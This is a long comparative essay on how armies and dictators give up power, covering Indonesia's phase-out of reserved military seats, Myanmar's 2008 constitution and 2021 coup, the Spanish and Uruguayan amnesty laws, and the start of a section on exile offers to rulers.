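Indonesia's founding president, Sukarno, started appointing soldiers to parliament after he dismissed the elected one in 1959, according to IPS, a news agency. General Suharto, who pushed Sukarno aside in the mid-1960s, kept the practice. SEAsite's *Brief History* describes a 1969 election law that created a House of Representatives with 360 elected and 100 appointed members. The House later grew to 500 members, 100 of them from the armed forces, which then included the police. The regime presented these seats as compensation for soldiers not being allowed to vote.

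| From | Armed forces' seats in the House | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 100 of 500 | Law 2 of 1985 |
| 1997 | 75 of 500 | Law 5 of 1995 |
| 1999 | 38 of 500 | Law 4 of 1999 |
| 2004 | None of 550 | Constitutional amendment of August 2000 |

Suharto first cut the number of seats reserved for soldiers while he was still firmly in power. Protests and an economic collapse forced him to resign in May 1998, and his deputy, B. J. Habibie, called free elections for June 1999. The law governing the new parliament cut the soldiers' seats again, by roughly half.

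The People's Consultative Assembly set the end date. It had 700 members, made up of the House and delegates from regions and social groups, and at the time it also chose the president. In August 2000 it amended the constitution so that voters would elect every member of the House, ending the 38 seats at the 2004 election. Its Decree VII/2000 let the armed forces stay in the Assembly itself until 2009 at the latest, but the Assembly withdrew that extension two years later. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that the Assembly had agreed to abolish the unelected seats by 2004, and quoted a political analyst, Arbi Sanit, who dismissed that session's constitutional changes as cosmetic.

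### Why the officers accepted

The evidence for the officers' motives is mostly circumstantial. In *Indonesia*, a short item on a military news site, Cole (2000) described the timetable as part of a deal "designed to avoid a coup" but named no source. Some politicians plausibly feared a coup. The timetable also suited the officers, because it let those already in parliament finish a full term.

By then the seats gave the armed forces little power. Their 38 members out of 700 were far too few to block an amendment, which needed two-thirds of the members present. The seats mattered most when the Assembly chose or removed a president, as in 2001, when it dismissed Abdurrahman Wahid with the support of the armed forces' members. The Assembly then gave the choice of president to the voters, starting in 2004, so the officers lost little by giving up the extra five years.

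Officers could also enter politics after retiring. In September 2004 Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general, won Indonesia's first direct presidential election. *Jakarta military bows out* (Asmarani, 2004) reports that about a week later the armed forces chief, General Endriartono Sutarto, told the Assembly that "we will really leave the arena of practical politics". Sutarto presented the withdrawal as a return to defence, which he could do more comfortably with a former general about to become president.

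### What the army kept

Indonesia's army kept its territorial command, a network of units that parallels the civil administration from the provinces down to the villages. The network gives officers influence over local politics and business without seats in parliament. The army's own businesses also largely survived. The 2004 armed forces law gave the government five years to take them over, but at the deadline it mostly left in place the foundations and cooperatives that owned them and put them under closer supervision.

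Few officers faced trial for abuses under Suharto or during the transition. The August 2000 amendments banned prosecuting anyone under a retroactive law, which Cole thought would make trials of officers much harder. Parliament nevertheless allowed special courts for past atrocities, and one tried 18 people for the violence in East Timor in 1999. It convicted six, and higher courts had cleared all of them by 2008.

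Decree VII/2000, which limited the armed forces' time in the Assembly, also provided for civilian courts to try soldiers accused of ordinary crimes. The officers left the Assembly five years early, but military judges went on trying soldiers for more than two decades. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2026) explains that the 2004 armed forces law repeated the promise of civilian trials but delayed them until parliament passed a new law on military justice, which successive governments put off. The Assembly seats could lapse without a further decision because they had an end date, but military trials continued because ending them required a new law.

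In October 2026, all nine judges of Indonesia's Constitutional Court found that the 1997 military justice law would become unconstitutional unless parliament amended it within two years. Two women whose relatives had died in incidents involving soldiers brought the case. One of those relatives was a 15-year-old boy. A military tribunal imposed a ten-month sentence for his killing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ending impunity, for good* (2026).

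The armed forces commander, General Agus Subiyanto, defended the military courts at the hearings, arguing that commanders needed authority over legal proceedings against their subordinates to maintain discipline and readiness (Global Voices, *In win against impunity, Indonesian court orders the reform of Military Justice*, 2026). He also said that military judges were independent and answered to the Supreme Court on legal matters. The Constitutional Court was not persuaded, because it saw a structural risk that the army's interests would conflict with a fair trial when the offence was not military.

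### The 2025 revision

In March 2025 Indonesia's parliament amended the armed forces law, raising the number of ministries and agencies where serving officers can hold civilian posts from ten to fourteen. Strangio (2025), in *Indonesian Parliament Passes Law Expanding Military’s Role in Government*, reported that civil society groups saw the change as a throwback to Suharto's New Order regime. The president by then was Prabowo Subianto, a retired general and Suharto's former son-in-law.

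On paper, the revision reverses a small part of the army's withdrawal from politics. Decree VII/2000 allowed soldiers to hold civilian office only after they had resigned or retired. The 2004 law had already made ten exceptions, and the revision added more. Officers must still leave the service before taking any civilian post outside the list, and the army has not regained any seats in parliament.

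In its editorial pages, The Jakarta Post was more worried about practice than about the list. It described a "creeping remilitarization" in which serving and retired officers were taking civilian posts and the government was using military methods to run programmes such as free school meals and rural cooperatives. It accepted that the reforms after 1998 had kept soldiers out of party politics, but complained that they had left officers' legal protection untouched, which is consistent with the record of the military courts.

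Opponents also challenged the content of the revised law in the Constitutional Court. CNN Indonesia's *Koalisi Sipil Desak MK Segera Putus Uji Materiil UU TNI* (2026) reported in September that the case had been running for about eleven months without a decision.

### The terms of Myanmar's 2008 constitution

Myanmar's army wrote its guarantees before it let anyone else govern. In 2003 the ruling generals announced a seven-step plan for what they called discipline-flourishing democracy, and in 2008 they put a constitution to a referendum that Fearon and Francois describe as stage-managed. It protected the army in several ways:

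- The commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of each house of parliament, or 166 of the 664 members of the two houses combined.
- Most important amendments need the votes of more than 75 per cent of all members, and some also need a referendum.
- The commander-in-chief nominates the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, all of them officers.
- The appointed officers choose one of three candidates for the presidency. Parliament elects one of the three as president, and the other two become vice-presidents.
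- Nobody may prosecute members of the earlier military governments for their official acts.

None of these provisions has an expiry date. The 498 elected members make up exactly 75 per cent of parliament, and a constitutional amendment needs more than 75 per cent, so at least one officer has to vote for it.

Myanmar's army could not block ordinary laws with its quarter of the seats, whereas Chile's appointed senators could with the right's help. It relied instead on the ministries it controlled. Until the end of 2018, the home ministry ran the General Administration Department, which handles tax collection, land and registrations in every township, so the army could obstruct a law after parliament had passed it.

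Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD) boycotted the first election, in 2010, and the army's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) won 80 per cent of the vote on a low turnout. Thein Sein, a reformist former general, became president and let the NLD contest by-elections in 2012, in which it won 43 of 45 seats. Foreign governments then began to ease sanctions, and aid and investment rose steeply.

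### What the veto stopped

The NLD won the 2015 election with three-quarters of the elected seats. Aung San Suu Kyi could not become president because her sons were British citizens. Ko Ni, a constitutional lawyer who advised her, devised the post of State Counsellor, which ranked above the president, and she took that instead. Parliament could create the post by ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority. The officers in parliament called the bill unconstitutional and refused to vote, but they could not defeat it.

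Fearon and Francois think that Than Shwe, the retired dictator, probably still had the final say and decided against the coup that the generals had hinted at in January 2016. He may have expected the NLD to disappoint its voters, and the army would have lost its new foreign support if it had staged a coup.

Ko Ni later proposed a referendum on a new constitution and was drafting it. A gunman shot him dead at Yangon airport in January 2017, and police later named a former lieutenant colonel as the organiser. Many people in Myanmar took the murder as a warning, and the NLD never called the referendum.

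The party instead followed the prescribed amendment procedure. According to Fearon and Francois, it submitted 114 amendments in January 2020 to reduce the army's role, and the officers' bloc defeated them all. One would have removed a clause that lets the lower house form a defence committee of appointed officers. ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020) records 412 votes in favour, a large majority but short of the 499 needed in a full parliament.

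One proposal would have reduced the army's share of parliament on a timetable much like Indonesia's, from 25 per cent to 15 after the 2020 election, 10 after 2025 and 5 after 2030. The officers voted against it too. They had no parliamentary reason to accept it, because the threshold for amending the constitution protected their seats for as long as they wanted them.

### The 2020 landslide and the coup

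With the support of the 166 appointed members, the army's party, the USDP, needed only 167 of the 498 elected seats, about a third, to elect a president. In November 2020 it won 33 of the 476 seats that voters filled, and the NLD won 396.

The army alleged election fraud but never produced evidence. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. Myint Swe, a former general whom the officers' bloc had chosen as a vice-president, became acting president, declared a state of emergency and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The army thus used one of its constitutional guarantees to give the coup a legal form.

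The army then kept the guarantees and changed who could run. It dissolved the NLD in 2023 for refusing to register under new rules, and it held elections in three phases in December 2025 and January 2026. Major opposition parties could not run or refused to. The Associated Press's *What to know as military-led Myanmar transitions back to an elected government* (2026) reports that voting took place in only 263 of the country's 330 townships because of the civil war that followed the coup.

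On 3 April 2026 parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes. The constitution bars the president from commanding the armed forces, so he had handed command to a close aide, General Ye Win Oo, a few days earlier (both reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge*, 2026). By November the USDP held 84 per cent of parliament, according to Reuters' *Myanmar plans April by-election, including in conflict areas*. That figure must refer to elected seats, because the army appoints a quarter of all members.

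Myanmar's parliament agreed on 5 November 2026 to form a committee to draft 43 constitutional changes that the president had sent it in July. The affected sections listed by DVB (2026), a Burmese news organisation, do not include the reserved seats, the 75 per cent threshold or the clause that kept Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency. She was still in detention in November.

In July the president promised special elections in 102 townships that could not vote. The election commission has since called by-elections for 4 April 2027 to fill 39 seats in the two national houses, but by The Straits Times' count only a third of these are in places where the authorities had cancelled voting (*Myanmar announces by-elections expanding parliament writ* (2026)). The war has killed more than 100,000 people, and on 18 November Min Aung Hlaing told parliament that he was planning a peace conference. He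 also said he was reconsidering relations with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, which still restricts Myanmar's participation (*Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026)).

### Why one army left and the other came back

| | Indonesia, 1999–2004 | Myanmar, 2011–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed seats | 38 of 500 | 166 of 664 |
| Veto on amendments | No | Yes |
| End date | 2004 for the House; 2009 for the Assembly, then 2004 | None |
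| Held outside parliament | Territorial command, businesses, military courts | Three ministries, jade, conglomerates, military courts |
| Prospects in elections | Old ruling party second in 1999, first in 2004; a retired general won the presidency | Army's party heavily defeated in 2015 and 2020 |

An army's willingness to accept an end date for its reserved seats was probably a sign that it could do without them, and the date itself may have done little more than make its departure orderly. Indonesia's army accepted a timetable and left on time. Myanmar's army had recently rejected one when it staged a coup in February 2021, but it still held all its seats and its veto, so it was not acting to save either.

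Both armies kept resources outside parliament, though Myanmar's had far more. Fearon and Francois cite an estimate by the campaign group Global Witness that Myanmar's jade production was worth $31 billion in 2014, about half of official national income, though they allow that the estimate may be too high. Entities connected to the army controlled most of the trade. Sean Turnell, an economist who advised Aung San Suu Kyi, guessed that the army's conglomerates controlled perhaps a fifth of the economy before the coup. Fearon and Francois argue that these holdings made the generals willing to share power.

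The size of the holdings could also have given the generals more to fear. The NLD government planned to disperse economic power, and parliament had taken some steps towards changing how the state licensed jade mining. Turnell, whom the army jailed after the coup, believed that his reforms had angered it. Fearon and Francois find it implausible that the NLD provoked the coup by going too far on the economy, policy or security. The army had tolerated the government's economic plans for years, and it staged the coup within three months of the election.

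That timing makes the army's electoral prospects the best-supported explanation for the coup. The generals' later actions also fit this explanation. They kept the army's seats, ministries and veto, removed the party that had beaten them and held another election. They had accepted a heavy defeat in 2015, when they could still hope that governing would make the NLD unpopular. By 2020 many of its supporters were disappointed, yet it won by more than before, even in areas where the army was strong. After that result, the generals could no longer expect to win the presidency by waiting.

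The landslide may also have shown the generals that fewer soldiers would obey them in future, which is how Fearon and Francois interpret it in their model. The commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had personal reasons as well. He was due to retire in July 2021, when he turned 65, and Japan Today's *Myanmar junta chief Min Aung Hlaing elected president by pro-military parliament* quotes an analyst who thinks he had long wanted to be president. The coup served both the army's interests and his own, and the sequence of events does not show which motivated it.

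The evidence that electoral prospects explain Indonesia's withdrawal is weaker. Golkar, Suharto's party, came second in 1999 and no party won a majority, so the army faced divided civilians who each wanted its goodwill. Its officers accepted the withdrawal timetable in 2000 and could not have known that a retired general would win the presidency four years later. Indonesia also differed from Myanmar in ways unrelated to elections. Suharto had ruled through a party and a bureaucracy as well as the army, whereas Myanmar's generals had governed directly for most of the time since 1962. Indonesia's army had also lost public standing when Suharto fell in 1998, while Myanmar's army began its transition without a comparable crisis.

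## Amnesties in Spain and Uruguay

Freely elected parliaments passed the laws that shielded the old regime's agents in Spain (1977) and Uruguay (1986), whereas Myanmar's generals wrote their own immunity. The Spanish and Uruguayan laws had no end date, and Spain's is still in force. Uruguay's began to weaken in 2005, when a new government used a power the law gave to the president and his ministers.

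### How an amnesty for prisoners came to cover the police

In Spain the demand for amnesty came from the regime's opponents. Francisco Franco had ruled since winning the civil war of 1936–39, and his courts jailed people for striking, organising parties and printing leaflets. The banned Communist Party adopted a policy of national reconciliation in 1956. By 1960, according to Rivera's *La amnistía de 1977 y los debates sobre el pasado* (2021), it wanted an amnesty for political prisoners and exiles that would also cover what both sides had done in the war. The opposition's proposed amnesty therefore included the regime's side long before anyone negotiated with the regime, though it covered acts in the war and not the conduct of the police.

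Franco died in November 1975. Over the next eighteen months his successors freed political prisoners in stages, each time accepting more serious offences.

| Measure | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pardon, November 1975 | No terrorism offences | About 700 political prisoners freed |
| Amnesty, July 1976 | No acts that harmed or endangered people | 287 of 373 political prisoners freed |
| Wider amnesty and pardon, March 1977 | No killings | 74 of 110 Basque prisoners freed |
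| Banishment, May 1977 | Open to prisoners held for killings | Prisoners sent to Belgium, Denmark, Austria and Norway |

Street protest drove much of Spain's move towards amnesty. Aguilar (1996) complained in *Collective Memory of the Spanish Civil War* that research on the transition had almost ignored the period's mobilisations. At least 100,000 people marched in Bilbao in July 1976. During a week of protests for amnesty in May 1977, police action left seven people dead in the Basque Country and Navarre. That month, Adolfo Suárez, the prime minister, told Basque nationalists that he could not free all the prisoners before the election because of pressure from the regime's hard-liners, especially the armed forces.

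After the election of 15 June 1977, only seventeen members of ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, were still in Spanish prisons. Each of the main opposition groups in the new parliament drafted a bill to complete the amnesty. The bill from Suárez's party, the Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), printed that autumn in the newspaper report *Amnistía gubernamental*, added a new provision. It ended any criminal liability that authorities, officials and police might have incurred while investigating the amnestied offences, and also covered officials' offences against people's rights.

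Six parliamentary groups merged their drafts, and the UCD's addition survived almost word for word. The text in Spain's official gazette, BOE's *Ley 46/1977, de 15 de octubre, de Amnistía* (1977), treats opponents and officials differently. It pardoned opponents according to date and motive:

- Before 15 December 1976, when voters approved Suárez's political reform, it covered every politically motivated offence, whatever the result.
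- From then until 15 June 1977, the offender must also have wanted to restore public liberties or win autonomy for one of Spain's peoples.
- From then until 6 October 1977, the offence must also have involved no serious violence against anyone.

Articles 2(e) and 2(f), which cover officials, mention no motive or date. The first covers offences committed while investigating or pursuing amnestied acts, and the second covers offences by officials and police "against the exercise of people's rights". Read together, they cover most of what a political police force does, including torture during interrogation.

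The army's influence is easier to see in article 6. Civil servants whom Franco had dismissed got their jobs back, but soldiers got only their pensions. As a result, the officers of the Democratic Military Union, who had organised secretly for democracy, could not return to the army. Several deputies regretted this in the debate, and one blamed conditions that the "de facto powers" had apparently set.

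On 14 October 1977 the lower house passed the amnesty bill by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions and one spoiled vote (Congreso de los Diputados, 1977). Nobody in the Senate voted against it, according to Delgado's (1977) report in the newspaper *Arriba*. The abstentions came from Alianza Popular, the party closest to the old regime, even though the law protected the dictatorship's police. Speaking for the party, Antonio Carro, a former minister under Franco, objected that a responsible democracy could not keep amnestying "its own destroyers".

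Accounts differ on how far the opposition understood what it was conceding. Rivera finds that nobody debated the UCD's addition, because everyone was thinking about ETA. Jaime Sartorius, a communist lawyer who helped draft the bill, wrote in 2010 that it was never meant to pardon Francoists. Rivera answers that nobody objected to the clauses and that anyone could see their consequences. The debate supports Rivera. Xabier Arzalluz, speaking for the Basque and Catalan nationalists, called the law an amnesty "from everyone to everyone". He said that those in power had also shed blood and practised terrorism, and he pointed out that former prisoners were now sitting beside men who had served in the governments that jailed them. The opposition gave up little in practice by making this concession in 1977, since the same police, judges and prosecutors were still in their posts and nobody was about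 to try them.

Spain's amnesty law freed 140 prisoners, at most 38 of them held for political offences. Its supporters had hoped for peace with both ETA and the army, but ETA killed more people between 1978 and 1980 than in any other three-year period, and in February 1981 army and Civil Guard officers seized parliament in an attempted coup. The officers' grievances were mainly terrorism and regional autonomy, so the amnesty may still have removed one motive for a larger revolt, though nobody can show that it did.

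### The law and the pact of forgetting

Spain's amnesty and its "pact of forgetting" are distinct, though people often conflate them. The amnesty is a statute that requires judges to close criminal cases. The pact was an informal, unsigned understanding among party leaders not to use the Civil War or the dictatorship against each other in politics. No court could enforce it, but it lasted because each side expected retaliation if it attacked.

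The historian Santos Juliá described the politicians of Spain's transition as deliberately setting aside a past they knew well, and historians kept publishing on the Civil War throughout the period. The silence was harder on victims. Rivera notes that honouring the victims of Franco's repression seemed at the time to contradict reconciliation, and that the victims of terrorism were invisible for years.

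The pact broke down while the law stayed in force. In October 2000 volunteers exhumed civil war victims at Priaranza del Bierzo, in León, and families elsewhere began asking for exhumations. Rivera adds that during the second term of José María Aznar, the conservative prime minister, the right began to defend its view of the past more aggressively, and parts of the left turned against the settlement of the 1970s. By then neither side feared that arguing about the civil war would bring the army back into politics.

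In 2007 a Socialist government passed a historical memory law. It recognised the victims, declared Franco's political courts illegitimate, supported the search for graves and ordered the removal of the regime's symbols from public places. But it did not annul those courts' sentences or change the amnesty.

### Garzón and the judges

In October 2008 Baltasar Garzón, the investigating judge at Spain's National Court who had ordered Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, opened a case on the killing and disappearance of more than 114,000 people between 1936 and 1951. He argued that these were crimes against humanity, which no amnesty could cover. He also argued that a disappearance continues until the victim is found, so the limitation period had not begun. The National Court ruled that he had no jurisdiction.

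Two right-wing groups then brought a private prosecution against Garzón, accusing him of knowingly giving an unjust decision by ignoring the amnesty. In February 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him but rejected his reasoning. It held that the amnesty was valid law and that only parliament could repeal it. It also observed that it was Franco's opponents who had demanded the amnesty. Garzón had already lost his post earlier that month, when the same court convicted him of illegally recording conversations between defendants and their lawyers in an unrelated corruption case.

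*Amnesty and (des) memory in the Spanish transition* blames parliament, for failing to legislate in its search for consensus, and the judges, for disregarding international law. Aguilar gives a similar explanation in *The Spanish Amnesty Law of 1977 in Comparative Perspective* (2012). Comparing Spain with Argentina and Chile, where judges eventually found ways around the amnesties, she attributes Spain's adherence to its law to a very conservative judiciary, weak public demand for trials, and little will in government or most of parliament. All three matter, because an amnesty that suits the judges does not need the threat of military force to last. When Garzón challenged Spain's amnesty, any danger of a coup had been over for at least two decades. Albertus and Menaldo's view that written guarantees can outlast the old rulers' power fits this better than Fearon and Francois's model does.

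In 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court refused to hear an appeal by Gerardo Iglesias, a former Communist leader who wanted the courts to investigate his torture under Franco. It cited the amnesty, the limitation periods and the rule that nobody may be punished under a criminal law passed after the act. The last of these is a considerable obstacle because Spain made crimes against humanity a separate offence only in 2004.

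The Democratic Memory Law of October 2022 tells judges to apply all Spanish laws, including the 1977 amnesty, in accordance with international law, under which war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture have no limitation period and cannot be amnestied. It also annulled the sentences of Franco's political courts and created a specialist prosecutor. In 2023 a Madrid judge heard Julio Pacheco, a former student activist, testify about his torture by the political police in 1975. Spanish courts had until then declined to take testimony from such victims. But admitting a complaint does not settle whether the amnesty applies, and an instruction about interpretation cannot easily overcome the ban on retroactive punishment. No Spanish court is known to have convicted an official for political repression under Franco, and the 1977 amnesty clauses have not been repealed.

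The law also keeps some of its prestige. The preamble to the amnesty for Catalan separatists, in BOE (2024), calls the 1977 law the most important Spanish precedent. The left-wing majority that passed both recent laws values the 1977 law for freeing prisoners but wants judges to disregard its protection of the police.

### What the officers were promised at the Naval Club

In June 1973 Uruguay's elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, dissolved parliament with the army's support. The generals removed him in 1976 and kept power. In 1980 they lost a plebiscite on the constitution they proposed. In July and August 1984 they negotiated their departure with the Colorado Party, the left-wing Broad Front and the small Civic Union at the Naval Club in Montevideo. The National Party, known as the Blancos, stayed away because the army had imprisoned its leader, Wilson Ferreira.

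The two sides agreed to hold an election in November 1984 in which neither Ferreira nor the Broad Front's leader could stand. The officers also got temporary guarantees. A National Security Council would advise the president, he would choose senior commanders from names the forces proposed, and military courts would keep some powers over civilians in an emergency. These rules would expire after about a year unless parliament made them permanent, which it did not.

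The published terms of the 1984 agreement did not mention past crimes, and the participants have disagreed ever since about whether they promised impunity. General Hugo Medina, who led the military side, later suggested that the negotiators were aware of the subject but never raised it. Party delegates, especially the Broad Front's, denied giving any assurance. The main evidence for a tacit promise has been the law passed two years later. Article 1 of the *Ley de Caducidad de la Pretension Punitiva del Estado* (IMPO, 1986) declares that the state's power to punish has expired "as a consequence of the logic of the events" that the agreement set in motion. The phrase suggests that impunity followed from the pact without claiming that anybody had agreed to it. This wording also suited the Blancos, who could vote for the law and blame the parties that had negotiated the pact.

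Within days of the handover in March 1985, Uruguay's parliament freed the remaining political prisoners and expressly excluded soldiers and police from the amnesty. This suggests that the officers had not been promised immunity seven months earlier. They may simply have assumed that no government would dare to try them. If so, they left without any guarantee against prosecution and relied on the force they still had.

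The Uruguayan army's strength won its officers an amnesty. During 1986 civilian judges began summoning officers accused of torture and disappearances. Medina, by then the army's commander, kept the summonses in a safe and made clear that his men would not appear. Parliament passed the Expiry Law on 22 December, just as the first officers were due in court. This is close to what Fearon and Francois expect after a full handover, when a government concedes to the army only enough to prevent a coup. But Uruguay's government made its concession in a permanent statute, so the army did not have to keep extracting it.

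### A guarantee in the president's hands

The Expiry Law covered offences that soldiers and police had committed before 1 March 1985 for political motives or while carrying out their duties, but excluded those committed for money. Under an unusual procedure in article 3, a judge who received a complaint had to suspend the case and ask the executive whether the law covered it. The executive had thirty days to reply. If it replied that the law applied, the judge had to close the file. The investigation continued if the executive replied that the law did not apply or failed to reply.

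For almost twenty years presidents answered that the law applied. Article 4 also required Julio María Sanguinetti, the first of them, to investigate the disappearances. He gave the job to a military prosecutor, who found nobody responsible. Leaving the decision to presidents protected officers whether or not judges agreed, but it also made that protection depend on who won the next presidential election.

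After the Broad Front won the 2004 election, President Tabaré Vázquez kept the law but read it narrowly. His government held that the law did not protect civilians, senior commanders who had given the orders, or people who had committed crimes abroad. Investigations could therefore reach the regime's leaders while many of their subordinates remained protected, which is the opposite of what departing rulers would normally want.

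Bordaberry was easy to prosecute because he was a civilian. Judges ordered his detention in 2006, and in early 2010 a court sentenced him to 30 years for attacking the constitution in the 1973 coup, for nine disappearances and for two political murders. He died under house arrest in 2011. General Gregorio Álvarez, the dictatorship's last president, received 25 years in October 2009 for the murder of 37 people whom the security forces had secretly brought from Argentina. He died in custody in 2016.

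The executive's power to decide which cases the law covered could still protect the army. In 2005 a judge asked whether the law covered the death of Nibia Sabalsagaray, a 24-year-old whom soldiers had detained in June 1974 and who, by the official account, had hanged herself the same day. The executive replied that it covered the soldiers and police but not any civilians. The prosecutor then challenged the law's constitutionality (Suprema Corte de Justicia, 2009). The Supreme Court had upheld the law by one vote in 1988, but on 19 October 2009 it held that articles 1, 3 and 4 were unconstitutional, partly because they gave the executive a decision that belonged to judges. In Uruguay such a ruling applies only to the case at hand, so it reopened the Sabalsagaray case but left the others closed. In 2013 a court convicted General Miguel Dalmao of Sabalsagaray's murder.

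### Two votes and a judgment from San José

Uruguayans voted on the law twice. After it passed, victims' relatives and their allies collected signatures from a quarter of the electorate, enough to force a referendum. Twenty years later, another petition led to a vote on annulling the law by constitutional amendment.

| Date | Proposal | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 1989 | Repeal the law | About 41%, with 56% for keeping it | Law kept |
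| 25 October 2009 | Annul it by constitutional amendment | About 48%, with more than half required | Amendment failed |

The second result is harder to interpret. Voters could support the amendment by putting a slip in the envelope with their ballot for president. There was no slip against it, so officials counted everyone who left the slip out as opposed. Some of them supported the officers, but others forgot, did not care or objected to annulling a law retroactively. Some voters may also have thought that trials could go ahead anyway, because the Supreme Court had ruled for the Sabalsagaray family six days before the vote and Álvarez was sentenced three days before it.

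In *Gelman v. Uruguay*, decided on 24 February 2011, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the Expiry Law had no legal effect because it was incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights, and that Uruguay must not let it block the investigation of the case. The case concerned María Claudia García, a pregnant nineteen-year-old whom Argentine agents abducted in Buenos Aires in 1976 and handed over to Uruguayan officers. The officers held her in Montevideo until she gave birth, and she then disappeared. They gave her daughter, Macarena, to a policeman's family, and Macarena learned who she was only in 2000.

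Parliament struggled to comply. In May 2011 a bill to cancel the law's effects failed on a tied vote in the lower house, after a Broad Front deputy refused to overrule the voters. Broad Front senator Eleuterio Fernández Huidobro, a former guerrilla whom the dictatorship had imprisoned for years, resigned his seat over the bill. In June President José Mujica's government revoked earlier decisions that particular cases fell under the law. In October, shortly before the limitation period might have run out on the remaining cases, parliament passed Law 18.831. It restored the state's full power to punish the crimes covered by the 1986 law, excluded the years since 1986 from any limitation period, and declared those crimes to be crimes against humanity.

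The beneficiaries went back to court, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the rules on limitation periods and crimes against humanity as retroactive. Trials continued, but more slowly. Many judges instead accepted the argument that the limitation period did not run while the law prevented prosecutors from acting. A specialist prosecutor's office, set up in 2018, has since won further convictions. Most of the accused were old by then, and the delay had already given them much of the protection from prosecution that the law was meant to provide.

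### Trading prosecution for consent

One argument for trading amnesty for a ruler's exit is that it may save lives. If Sutter is right that a ruler who expects punishment will stay in power, insisting on a trial may prolong the dictatorship and add to its victims, so letting torturers go free may protect others from torture. Amnesty also has a practical advantage, because new democracies have few honest judges and many urgent tasks, and the police whom a government would prosecute are often the only police it has.

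Diane Orentlicher, an American lawyer, set out the opposing legal case in *Settling Accounts*, a 1991 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. She argued that treaties on genocide and torture expressly oblige states to prosecute, and that a state breaches customary international law if it leaves a pattern of torture, killings or disappearances entirely unpunished. A government could meet this duty by trying those most responsible. It could delay trials while it faced a real threat to the nation's survival, but could not permanently abandon them to placate the army.

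She also thought the duty would help weak governments, because a president with no legal power to grant impunity can tell his generals so. The new government then benefits from being unable to make a promise, which is the reverse of the usual commitment problem. This helps only if the generals have already left power, as they had in Uruguay by 1986. The same duty gives a ruler who is still deciding whether to leave a reason to stay.

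Carlos Nino, an Argentine philosopher who had advised his country's first president after military rule, replied to Orentlicher in the same volume of the journal. He thought punishment could be valuable, and the government he advised had put the junta's leaders on trial, but he objected to a rule that ignored circumstances. A government that provokes a coup by prosecuting may bring back the abuses that the duty to prosecute is meant to prevent. His objection is strongest when the danger is real and near, and Orentlicher partly answers it by allowing delay. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should judge the danger, which matters because any government that wants to avoid trials can claim that the army is restless.

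Uruguay's experience supports both sides of the debate. In 1986 the officers were openly refusing to obey the courts, and a confrontation might have ended badly. By the 2000s the threat had gone, and the army did nothing when the courts convicted two former heads of state. This sequence resembles Orentlicher's delay more than a permanent bargain, though nobody in 1986 had planned it, and the convictions came too late for many families. Spain never reached the stage of convictions. Its experience suggests that waiting for a safe moment may in practice mean never prosecuting, because limitation periods expire, witnesses die, and judges grow used to the law. Neither case shows what a ruler would do today, because the officers who left power in the 1970s and 1980s had no reason to expect a judgment like *Gelman*.

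### Whether a popular vote can validate an amnesty

Uruguay is a good test because its amnesty had more democratic legitimacy than almost any other. An elected parliament passed it, and most voters chose to keep it after a free campaign in which victims' relatives made their case. According to a later Uruguayan judgment published by the Poder Judicial, lawyers for accused officers used the vote to argue that only the electorate could keep or revoke a law that had gone to a referendum, and that the officers had acquired a right not to face trial.

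The argument overstates what the voters decided. In 1989 they declined to repeal a statute, and a statute that survives a referendum is still subject to the constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 2009. The choice was not entirely free either. The army had defied the courts two years earlier, and some people presumably voted to keep the law because they feared what would follow its repeal. The vote is good evidence of how Uruguayans judged the risk, but weaker evidence that they thought the officers deserved to escape punishment.

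In *Gelman*, the Inter-American Court went further and held that majority support, even in two popular votes, could not make the amnesty law legitimate under international law, because the protection of human rights limits what majorities may decide. The facts of the case make this persuasive, since the majority was giving up a claim that belonged mainly to other people. María Claudia García was Argentine and would have had no vote in Uruguay had she lived. Her daughter was twelve in 1989 and did not know that the law concerned her.

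Roberto Gargarella, an Argentine constitutional theorist, criticised the court for giving so little weight to the votes. He argued that it treated Uruguay's law much like the amnesties that juntas had granted themselves, even though parliament and the public had debated it and citizens had voted on it twice. He has a point about how courts should reason, since a law that citizens adopted after open debate deserves more respect from judges than a dictator's decree. A court that sets such a law aside should explain its decision more fully. But judges could show that respect by, for example, leaving the choice of sentences or the order of cases to parliament, without having to close every investigation.

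A referendum also gives the officers a poor guarantee, because later voters can withdraw an amnesty that earlier voters upheld. In 2009, the campaign to annul Uruguay's amnesty fell short by about two per cent of the vote.

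## Exile offers to dictators

A ruler who doubts that an amnesty will last can ask to leave the country instead. In an exile deal, he gives up power to the opposition and a third country lets him live there. A new government that wants to try him then has to persuade the host government to hand him over. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, therefore considers departure the best guarantee a ruler can have against his old enemies.

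### Why a host can promise what the opposition cannot

A host country usually has much less to gain than the opposition from breaking a promise to the ruler, because it does not need to satisfy the ruler's victims or remove a rival. It can also keep the promise by doing nothing.

Escribà-Folch (2008), in *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder*, gives another reason for a ruler to prefer leaving. Escribà-Folch assumes that the opposition would rather pardon a dictator who stays than see him settle abroad, partly because it might be able to try him once the new regime is secure. A ruler who suspects that he could be tried later will have little trust in the pardon.

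In Escribà-Folch's model, the ruler's choice depends on *w*, the probability that he wins if he fights, and *h*, the probability that a host takes him in instead of extraditing him. The model starts after he has lost power, but the same comparison applies to a ruler still in office. Suppose that safe exile is worth half as much to him as staying in power, and that defeat and extradition are worth nothing. If he is certain the host will take him in, he will fight only if his chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If *h* is 0.4, the offer of exile is worth a fifth as much as staying in power, and he will fight if his chance of winning is above 20 per cent.

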